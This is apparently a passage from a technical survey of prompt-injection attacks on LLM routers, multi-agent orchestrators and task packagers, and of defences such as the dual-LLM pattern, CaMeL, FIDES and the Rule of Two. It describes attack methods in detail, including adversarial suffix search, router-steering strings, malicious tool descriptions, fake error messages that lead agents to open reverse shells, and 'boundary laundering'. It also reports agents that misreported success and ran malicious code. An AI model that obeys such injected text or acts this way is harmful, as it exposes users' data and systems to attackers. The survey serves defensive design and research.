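*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found that an automated search for misleading text did far more damage than familiar injections. Injections such as "Ignore previous instructions" and a forged copy of Jev's own answer changed no correct decisions in 10,240 paired tests on emails. The search program adds a short suffix to a document, makes 64 variants at a time by changing words, and keeps the 16 that most raise the probability of the wrong answer. A search of 2,000 queries on an email took about two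 minutes and cost about ten cents. In one case, Jev was 99% confident that the correct answer about an email was "yes". After the program added "question: is 'no' accurate", Jev gave "no" a probability of 77%.

The same program also searched for suffixes that would work on many documents. For each of nine datasets, it developed one suffix on ten documents, and the suffixes changed the answers for 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%). A neutral note changed none. In the most extreme case, a suffix developed on full-length scientific papers changed 90–100% of answers in five other datasets that asked different questions. The average across all 72 pairs of datasets was 18%.

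Jev takes the developer's question and the untrusted text in separate fields, much like the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. But Jev has to read the untrusted text to answer the question, so the text can affect the answer even if it contains no command. Five suffixes were still phrased as a question about whether the negative answer was accurate, and telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted did not make them less effective.

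These results don't measure the risk for an eight-way router, because the search tried only to change answers from "yes" to "no". *DecisionRobust* (2026) covers tool and skill routing and finds that robustness varies between tasks and types of attack. The retailer could hide the probabilities from outsiders to prevent a direct search against its router. But an attacker could still rent the same model, find a suffix that works on a task of their own, and try it on the support desk.

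### Steering the choice between models

Many services use a router to choose between a cheap language model and an expensive one. The router scores each query's difficulty and sends the query to the expensive model if the score reaches a threshold. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues looked for short strings, which they called confounder gadgets, that would raise any query's score.

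Shafran and colleagues' program starts with one token repeated several times. In each round it picks a random position, tries 32 replacement tokens and keeps the version with the highest score, for up to 100 rounds. The attacker can then put the finished string in front of any query. The researchers tested this on four open-source routers, with thresholds meant to split queries about evenly between a cheap model and an expensive one. Depending on the router and the type of question, the strings moved 73–100% of the cheap model's queries to the expensive one.

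They then tried the same 40 strings on commercial routers whose workings they couldn't see:

- At Unify, the strings moved an average of 79–91% of the cheap model's queries, depending on which open-source router the program had used to find them. The cost rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- At NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%. This router already sent 82% of unmodified queries to the expensive model.
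- At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every query to GPT-4o and raised the total cost more than eightfold. The others used there had no reported effect on routing.

Plain requests to treat a query as complex didn't work well. Jev also resisted instructions but was vulnerable to a search, so an operator who tests a router only with injected commands will probably overestimate its security.

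An attacker may also want to send queries to the weaker model. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same four kinds of router with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. On school mathematics problems, the best attack on one router diverted 94.8% of the strong model's queries to the weak model, and the system's score fell from 38 to 15.1 out of 100. On 250 harmful prompts, the attack diverted 92.4% of the strong model's queries, and the proportion of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. Another router, a fine-tuned version of Llama, was much harder to steer with the same method, and harmful answers did not increase.

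Detectors of manipulated queries have had mixed results. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that rejects text a language model scores as unnatural. At one setting it caught 97% of manipulated queries and falsely flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed the attack's search to favour natural-looking strings, the filter caught none at the same setting. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect manipulated queries and report detection above 99%, with false alarms below 2.5% on average. Those figures are for known attacks, and an attacker who can test strings against the classifier may evade it more often.

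An operator can limit the cost of the attack without detecting it by capping each customer's daily use of the expensive model. The cap works however the attacker phrases the query. Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often.

### Lists that outsiders can extend

The eight queues form a fixed list because only the retailer can add queues. Agents often choose instead from a library of tools that accepts contributions from strangers. A retriever first selects the tools whose descriptions best match the task, and a language model then picks one. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can publish a tool with a description written to get it selected at both steps.

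An attacker can write a malicious tool's description by testing it on an imitation of the system, built with their own models, without seeing the target's model, retriever or library. The description has two parts. The first resembles the requests users are likely to make, so that the retriever includes the tool among its candidates. The second leads the model to choose it over the others. Shi and colleagues developed descriptions on Llama-3.3-70B and used them against GPT-4o, which chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a set of tool-selection tasks.

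Training the model to resist injections didn't help much. StruQ, one such method, still let 99.71% of attacks succeed. A filter for unnatural text missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions written by a language model.

In this attack, the selector's answer passes validation because the malicious tool is on the list. The operator therefore has to control the tools' descriptions as well as their names. Approving a tool once may not be enough, because some tool servers can change a tool's description afterwards. A router's program can avoid this by storing a copy of each approved description and showing the model only that copy.

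### What a wrong but permitted choice can do

The number of bits in a choice is a poor measure of the harm it can cause. For example, a single bit can decide whether a fraud report goes to an investigator or to an archive.

The sender of an email usually gains little if it is misrouted, but the email may include text written by someone who would benefit. Suppose a dishonest seller on the retailer's marketplace hides an instruction in its order confirmations. When customers forward a confirmation to complain about the seller, the router files their complaints under "product suggestions", which an employee reads once a month. The seller gains weeks before anyone investigates, even though the router sent every complaint to a permitted destination.

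The same trick can expose private data. If one of the eight queues goes to an outside repair firm, a misrouted complaint could give the firm a customer's address and payment details. A tampered model could misroute emails this way even if they contain no injection.

Ordinary code can remove some options before the model chooses. For example, it can exclude the repair firm's queue whenever an email contains a card number or comes from a customer who hasn't bought anything repairable. It can also send a person any email that has waited two days. These rules limit how much a wrong choice can expose and how long it can cause delay, but they don't check whether the router chose correctly. If teams can send emails back to the router, the retailer also needs to limit how often an email can return, or an attacker could keep one circulating and run up costs.

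Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that every request on a customer service chatbot's list is safe to execute. A designer has to check that assumption for each destination by asking what would happen if the worst possible email arrived there.

### Content that redirects an orchestrator

An orchestrator is a router that chooses repeatedly. It sends part of a task to one agent and, unlike an action selector, reads the result before deciding which agent should act next. It usually also writes instructions for the next agent. Even if it can choose from only five agents, a wrong choice can be disastrous if one of them can run code.

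Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this. In their simplest attack, a user asks to see the contents of a file:

1. The orchestrator asks the file agent to read it.
2. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the file opens only if someone runs it as a program, and then some malicious code. The file agent returns the text.
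3. The orchestrator takes the message for a genuine report of a problem and sends the file to the agent that runs code.
4. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can enter commands on the user's computer.

The file agent had read-only permission, but the orchestrator acted on what the agent returned. Triedman and colleagues call this an instance of Hardy's confused deputy.

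The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building such systems, changing the default settings as little as possible. They ran AutoGen with three orchestrators (Magentic-One, Selector and Round-Robin), and Crew AI and MetaGPT with one each. The main test measured whether a web page could lead the system to download and run the attacker's file. It used two wordings of the user's request and three fake error messages, with ten trials of each combination. To measure success safely, the researchers changed the code agent to record an attempt to run the malicious code and then stop. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

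| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45–64% for the five systems. Their results by model give averages of about 49–77%, apparently because the paper swaps the AutoGen averages for this test and the local-file test.

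Three known templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. Asking directly for a reverse shell never worked with GPT-4o, but on every system the same model ran the malicious code in more than half of the web attacks. A fake error message looks like an obstacle to the user's task, which these systems are designed to get around.

The attack also worked in other forms. Its average success rates on AutoGen were 19–22% when a single page held both the message and the code, and 27–36% when the text was in a screenshot. On Crew AI, the researchers tried to make the system collect a user's personal data and send it to the attacker. This succeeded in 23–65% of trials with a local file and 3–27% with a web page, depending on the models.

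Refusals by individual agents didn't always stop the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file agent then wrote its own reverse shell, with a comment warning against running it, and the code agent ran it.

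The models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones. But the weakness in the design doesn't depend on the model, and a fixed order of agents doesn't remove it. AutoGen's Round-Robin orchestrator makes no choices, because the agents take turns in a set sequence, yet the attack still succeeded 60–100% of the time. Each agent could see part of the shared history, so the attacker's text could influence the code agent when its turn came.

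A safer orchestrator would receive only a status from a fixed list, such as "read", "not found" or "no permission", while the file's contents went straight to the user. The file agent could still report the wrong status, but it couldn't send the orchestrator an instruction to run anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer a less restrictive option, in which the model sets a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. If running code isn't on that list, a fake error message can't add it, though the message may still affect the contents of the permitted actions.

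*Comment and Control* (2026) examines similar attacks on automated workflows. It concludes that partial controls are brittle even when they sit outside the model's context. Its first recommendation is to let only authorised users start the agent, or to require a maintainer's approval before outside text can trigger privileged work. A public support desk can't adopt this for its router, since anyone may write to the desk, but it could require approval before an email leads to a large refund.

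### Replacing the model with fixed rules

The retailer could also replace the model with a simple program that sends every email containing "charged twice" to billing and every email containing "send back" to returns. Such rules have no weights to tamper with, cost almost nothing to run, and always send the same email to the same queue. When an email goes to the wrong queue, an employee can find out which rule sent it there.

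Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect a rule-based router to be more robust against attack than a trained one. The dishonest seller could put "product suggestion" in white text, and a keyword rule would match it as readily as visible text. The seller would only have to guess the keywords and wouldn't need a search program.

Rules also misroute emails from honest customers. Someone who writes "two payments left my account for one grinder" has used neither keyword, so the email goes to the general queue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same problem in their file assistant. With a fixed set of commands, most of the work falls to whoever designs the commands, and the assistant loses most of its ability to handle loosely worded searches. In their chatbot example, the system wrongly blocks any reasonable request that the developers didn't anticipate.

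The retailer could also avoid the model by putting a menu on the contact form. Customers would choose the queue themselves, so text that a seller had hidden in a forwarded confirmation would have no effect. Some customers would choose the wrong queue by mistake, and some would deliberately pick the one that answers fastest. If the retailer could accept that, it can also accept a model that lets senders misroute their own emails. The remaining risks come from other people's text and from a faulty model.

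For most of the eight queues, a wrong choice causes a delay of a few hours, and the model's flexibility is worth that risk. But an email sent to the repair firm's queue can't be taken back. The retailer could require a fixed rule or an employee's decision for that queue and let the model choose among the other seven.

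## Packagers that write task descriptions for others to carry out

A router outputs one label from a short list, so ordinary code can check the whole output. A packager must state who the customer is, what should happen and how much money is involved, so an attacker who takes it over can do more than misdirect a task. How much more the attacker can do depends on the form of the task description and on whether the packager writes it before or after reading untrusted text.

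### What an injection can change in each field

So far, the support desk's work order has had three fields, and any refund amount has gone in the free-text description. Suppose the retailer gives the amount its own field and has ordinary code check each work order before passing it on.

| Field | What the code accepts | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | one of five listed actions | 2.3 bits |
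| Customer number | only the account that matches the sender | 0 bits |
| Amount | €0.01 to €100.00 | 13.3 bits |
| Description | 500 tokens of any text | about 7,800 bits |

The last column uses the same calculation as for the router's labels. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000⁵⁰⁰ different 500-token descriptions, so one description can carry up to 500 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 7,800 bits. It could hold the 128-bit key from the router example 60 times.

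An injected line can change the action type from "refund" to "replacement", so the shop sends a second coffee grinder. It can't add an action the retailer left off the list, such as changing a customer's bank details.

An email desk can compare the customer number with the sender's account, as long as the mail system has confirmed that the sender's address isn't forged. An injection that changes the number can then only get the work order rejected. Code could also fill in this field, as in the capability design for the executor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a related case, a furniture retailer's chatbot, where a customer might use an injection to return somebody else's order. They suggest asking for the customer's credentials before such an action, or locking the model to that customer's data for the whole session.

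An injection has more room to alter the amount. It can raise €79 to €100, for example, which the retailer can prevent by accepting only amounts that match one of the customer's payments. But a value can pass every check and still be wrong. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives a banking example in which a list of approved payees blocks an injected payment to a stranger's account but not a second payment to a biller on the list.

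The description has no comparable check. An injection can insert a claim that the finance team has approved a year of refunds, or that the amount field contains a typing error. If the executor is ordinary code that uses only the other three fields, this text has no effect until an employee reads it. If the executor is a model with an unrestricted refund tool, the text may override everything the retailer checked. A shorter length limit would reduce how much data the description can leak, but it wouldn't prevent this attack, because "refund all orders" is only a few tokens long.

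*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a program that automatically identifies authority fields, which decide whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an account or an amount. The program reads each tool's technical description. If the tool changes something, the program treats every argument as an authority field unless the description marks it as free text, a date or time, or a choice from a set list. It accepts a value in an authority field only if the user's own request states it exactly. It doesn't restrict the text of a message.

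CapLite's rule relies on the request being trustworthy. If the support desk treated a customer's email as the request, an attacker could state the values he wanted in an email.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

The retailer can also limit a packager by making it write the task description before any model reads untrusted content. This design is known as plan-then-execute, and the packager is usually called a planner because it writes a whole sequence of tool calls.

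The planner needs a request that the retailer trusts, since the pattern offers no protection against an injection in the request itself. The retailer could write one standing request for every email in the billing queue: find the payment that the customer made twice, refund it, and send a receipt to the address the customer gives. The system then works as follows:

1. The planner reads the standing request and the list of tools, but no email. It plans four calls, which fetch the email, list the sender's payments, refund one payment and send one receipt. It leaves blanks for the payment and the address.
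2. Ordinary code stores the plan and rejects any call that isn't next on it.
3. The executor's model reads the email and the list of payments, and fills in the blanks.
4. The executor makes the last two calls and stops.

The white text about a year of refunds now fails. The executor's model may still follow it, but the plan contains only one refund, and the code rejects a second.

An injection can still corrupt the blanks, even when the desk makes exactly the calls in the plan. If the white text says that the double payment was for a €95 kettle, which the customer bought once and kept, the desk may refund the kettle. Or a dishonest seller may hide a line in an order confirmation, which the customer then forwards with her complaint. The desk then sends the receipt, with her home address on it, wherever that line directs.

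Harmless-looking tools can also be enough for an attack. In the file assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model might commit to using only "find" and "mv". An injection could still make it use "find" to locate sensitive files and "mv" to move them to a public network drive.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the executor only the tool for its current step. If a plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor shouldn't be able to send email while it is calculating. At the support desk, the model would have no refund tool while reading the email.

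Del Rosario and colleagues describe executors ranging from a simple loop over function calls to a full agent that makes its own decisions within each step. The fixed plan guarantees less as the steps become broader. If one step were "resolve the complaint" and the executor had a refund tool, an injection could still make it issue a year of refunds within that step.

### Separating the reader from the tools

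Under plan-then-execute, the same model may read an email and write the arguments of tool calls. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing these jobs between two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls, and reads only trusted input. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

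For the billing email, the exchange might go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name EMAIL, and tells the privileged model only that it has done so.
2. The privileged model asks which payment in the sender's account EMAIL complains about. The controller gives the email and the list of payments to the quarantined model and stores its answer as PAYMENT.
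3. The privileged model asks for a refund of PAYMENT. The controller replaces the name with the stored value and calls the refund tool.

The privileged model sees the names but never the contents, so it can choose each step as it goes without reading the attacker's text. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check its answer and show it to the privileged model. The quarantined model then works like the support desk's router.

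The dual-LLM pattern stops an attack that plan-then-execute may allow. If the executor's model follows an injected instruction, it could use the payment lookup on another customer's account and copy the results into the receipt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack on an email assistant, in which an injection makes the assistant search for extra confidential information and hide it in a reply. In the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model can't look anything up and receives only what the controller gives it.

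The quarantined model can still give a false answer. It may identify the kettle as the disputed payment, or return the seller's address when asked where the receipt should go. The privileged model can't detect the error because it receives only a name for the answer. The quarantined model can also leak whatever it was given to read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a formal example in which an injection adds no tool call but makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends.

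Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He also worried that one mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model and make the rest of the work pointless.

### Tracking where each value came from

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which addresses the problem of false answers. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For the billing queue, the program might be:

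```
email    = get_latest_email("billing")
payments = list_payments(email.sender)
disputed = ask_reader("Which payment was made twice?", email, payments)
address  = ask_reader("Where should the receipt go?", email)
refund(disputed)
send_receipt(disputed, address)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, called capabilities in CaMeL, that record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `address` carries the email's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their tags.

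The retailer's policy for `send_receipt` might allow an address only if it comes from the customer's account or from the standing request. The seller's address comes from the email, so the interpreter stops the redirected receipt, which both earlier designs allowed, and can send the call to an employee for approval. But it also stops the call when a customer honestly asks for the receipt at her work address, because that address comes from the email too.

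The kettle attack can get past a policy that checks only where data came from. The correct answer, the coffee grinder, also depends on the email, so such a policy can't tell the two payments apart. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gap in CaMeL's policy for a money transfer tool, which requires the recipient to come from the user but not the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, text planted on the shop's web page can raise the payment. The retailer could stop the kettle attack by requiring that the payment appear twice in the records, but a person who understands the retailer's business has to write that rule, because it depends on knowing what a double charge is.

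An attacker can also exploit choices within the program. If the program refunds customers who were charged twice and sends a replacement to those whose goods arrived broken, an injection can influence which of the two happens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They used fake cookie pop-ups inside advertisements to lead an agent to websites the attacker chose. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie pop-ups, so the attack needed no new instruction.

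The tags themselves can miss something. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, identified two ways for a secret to leak past CaMeL's tracking:

- When a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL tags the variables that the program changes as a result. If the condition is false and the program changes nothing, CaMeL adds no tag, even though the unchanged variable can also reveal the secret.
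- The interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that CaMeL doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

An outsider would probably struggle to exploit the first leak, because the model that writes the program doesn't read the outsider's text. The model could still write a leaky program by accident.

The CaMeL paper does not claim to solve prompt injection. In the passages Willison quotes, it says that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and that people who face too many approval requests may start to approve everything. It also leaves a formal proof of the design to later work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with checks on a program before it runs.

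### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools for office work, Slack, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 949 pairings of a task with an injection. The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests support much of the security claim, but they also show that agents complete far fewer tasks under these designs, at least with small models.

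Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL's published code and policies on 15 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, 13 of which had 12 billion or fewer. They compared it with their own design, CapLite, and three other designs in which the agent's model also writes something that code enforces. The table shows averages over the models, except for the attacks, which are totals out of 13,935. It leaves out one AgentDojo injection meant only to get a sentence into the final answer, which CapLite doesn't try to prevent.

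| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | rules for permitted calls | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | a graph of planned calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | a planned sequence and a checklist of arguments | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | a program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
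| CapLite | a plan, which fixed rules then check | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL let through 0.14% of the attacks, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks involved a single small model. But agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with CaMeL as without it. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of the final programs wouldn't run, even after up to ten repair attempts, and on one model the figure was 68%.

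Xu and colleagues observe that a model's mistakes let attacks through if it writes rules about what the agent may do, but make the task fail if it writes the program that the agent runs. Larger models didn't make the rules safer. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. A retailer should therefore be wary of letting its packager write the executor's permissions as well as the task.

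These figures probably understate what CaMeL can do, because it was designed for large hosted models and Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival system. Even with larger models, the evidence on its usefulness is mixed. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Without those checks, CaMeL controls which calls the agent makes but not which values go into them, so the retailer would lose its protection against the redirected receipt.

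CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o on the median AgentDojo task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text.

AgentDojo is a limited test of security because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, its attacks are fixed texts, while a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Xu and colleagues added two attacks aimed at their own design. In one, the attacker plants a record that matches the user's description of something else. This attack succeeded against CaMeL in two of 104 attempts.

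### When one agent writes another's instructions

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. At the support desk, the executor takes the packager's work order as its instructions, which can undo CaMeL's protection even if both agents run it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. A user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator could call one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

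The database agent and the orchestrator correctly stored the planted text as a value that neither planner read. The orchestrator's program inserted a summary of the data into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a trusted request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

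Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes between agents. They also prove that in any system where one tool returns untrusted data and agents can put the results of one call into a request to another agent, there is some user request for which the untrusted data can change another agent's plan.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into a message and a set of named variables. The receiving agent's planner reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The support desk could split its work orders the same way. The message would be a sentence the retailer wrote in advance, such as "Refund the disputed payment and send a receipt". The packager's description would be a variable that only a quarantined model reads. The work order would still have a free-text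 field, but the executor would no longer take instructions from it.

In tests on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the separate agents relied on boundary laundering.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences, so the benchmark can't measure what they add to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model might still fail against adaptive attacks. They also ran every agent without policies on tool-call arguments, so their result is weak evidence about the kettle attack, which changes an argument without needing a new call.

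### Adoption in widely used products

Google's Chrome browser comes closest among widely used products, but it has adopted only part of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic, a second model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content. Its design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL.

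The agent's main planner still reads web pages before deciding what to do, which Parker acknowledges leaves it vulnerable to injection. Unlike CaMeL, which shields the model that writes the plan, Chrome shields the critic that checks it. The critic's narrow view protects it from injected text but may also make a wrong but plausible argument hard to spot. Chrome's other safeguards include limits on which websites the agent can use for a task and a request for the user's permission before a purchase.

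In May 2026, Microsoft made a related design available to developers by adding FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes built on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. The existence of a toolkit feature and prototypes doesn't show that people are using agents with this protection switched on.

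Smaller companies have shown interest too. Sequrity AI's *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* explains the approach to customers of its service. Ilia Shumailov, who works there, co-wrote the studies by Foerster and colleagues and by Peters-Gill and colleagues, so the company has a stake in their results. C1, which isolates agents from one another, writes in *Splitting AI agents to contain prompt injection* that it is watching CaMeL closely. By late 2026, there was no clear public case of a widely used agent whose planner never reads untrusted content.

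### The cost in usefulness

Xiang and colleagues argue that fixing a plan in advance limits general-purpose agents too much. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plot last week's sales, but the plan calls a billing service whose address has changed. A flexible agent would read the error message, look up the new address and carry on, while an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. Debugging a program is even harder to plan, because each test result determines what the agent should try next.

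A plan can include branches for expected problems, but nobody can list every error in advance, and each branch gives an attacker a choice to influence. Xiang and colleagues add that AgentDojo hides much of this drawback because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) similarly criticizes the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL for not letting the quarantined model return any context to the planner.

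Planning also gets harder as the number of things an agent might encounter grows. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) says that such designs have so far worked only in simple settings, where the planner knows every tool and what it does. Foerster and colleagues had already tried CaMeL on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo. The best version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

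Defenders of separation can reply that the loss shrinks as models improve, but the results below cover only five models, too few to establish a trend. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was still a considerable 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two by less than one further point.

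A planner can also receive some feedback without reading untrusted text. In *Kaer* (2026), agents report failures to the planner by choosing from a fixed list of conditions, and the system checks each revised plan against its policies. In the billing example, an agent could report that the service's address no longer works. An attacker could cause a false report but couldn't write the planner a message. Xiang and colleagues would go further and let a model judge proposed changes to a plan if it sees a structured summary instead of the raw text, though they accept that this gives up any complete guarantee.

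The objection is also weaker for narrow jobs. Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents and exclude those that follow a predefined workflow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that even an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on the content of an email.

The support desk's work is narrower than that. The retailer's programmers could write and test the six-line billing program themselves, along with programs for other common complaints. No model would have to write a program while customers wait, which would avoid the problems that made CaMeL fail so many tasks in Xu and colleagues' test. A model would still read the emails and could pick the wrong payment. If a refund failed because the customer's card had expired, an employee would have to finish the job, unless the programmers had planned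 for that case.

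## Withdrawing permissions once untrusted content has been read

CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Many agents can't work that way, because the same model has to, for example, read an email and then decide what to do about it. Their operators can still limit which permissions the model has while untrusted text is in its context, or withdraw permissions when that text arrives.

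### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He counts any tool that can make a web request as outside communication, even if it only loads an image.

His example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. Through this one server, an agent could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code repositories, and open pull requests, which propose changes to a project. An attacker could file an issue with instructions for the agent to copy private data into a public pull request.

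Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window. Meta says an agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval, if a task needs all three properties in one session. An email assistant could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by working without sensitive data, or by sending new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

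In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. For example, if the retailer had an agent that read public product reviews and posted replies, an injected review could make it post a link to a fraudulent shop. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

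### Three compliant components joined together

Each component of the support desk appears to pass the Rule of Two:

| Component | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: change or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | customer's email | none | none beyond a queue name |
| Packager | customer's email | customer-number lookup | none beyond a work order |
| Executor | none, if work orders count as trusted | customer database | refunds and record changes |

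Together, the components have all three properties. The white text arrives in the email, the packager copies its instruction into the work order, and the executor pays out a year of refunds. A designer who applies the trifecta to one component at a time leaves the same gap, because components that each lack at least one of the three ingredients can together pass a customer's details to an outsider.

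The Rule of Two lets an agent drop a property by starting a new session. That helps only if none of the attacker's text enters the new context. The executor starts with an empty context, but it first reads a work order that the attacker may have influenced.

The retailer could apply the rule to the whole chain by treating a work order as untrusted whenever the packager has read untrusted content. The executor would then have all three properties, and every refund would need a supervisor. To automate some refunds, the retailer has to know which parts of a work order came from the email.

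Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening any internal system. Information-flow control applies the same idea to individual pieces of data.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's FIDES labels data and combines the labels. FIDES treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read an item, and only people on both items' lists may read a combination of the two. If the customer and the billing team may read an order, and the billing and repair teams may read a repair note, only the billing team may read a summary of both.

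In a basic agent, everything the model reads goes into one context, whose label combines the labels of its contents. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context shaped an answer, so each later answer gets the label of the whole context. Before a tool call, ordinary code can apply two policies:

- A consequential call may proceed only if the model chose the call and its arguments in a trusted context.
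- A call that sends data may proceed only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

Under the first policy, reading an email in effect withdraws the refund tool, because the code then blocks any refund the model requests. The second policy limits what the agent can disclose and to whom, although an injection can still influence the agent.

The first policy would stop a basic agent from doing most useful work after it reads its first email. FIDES therefore stores a tool's result in a variable if adding it to the context would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planner sees only the variable's name, much as in the dual-LLM pattern, but it can read other results directly. It can also pass the variable to another tool, so it can send a message with a trusted recipient and an untrusted body.

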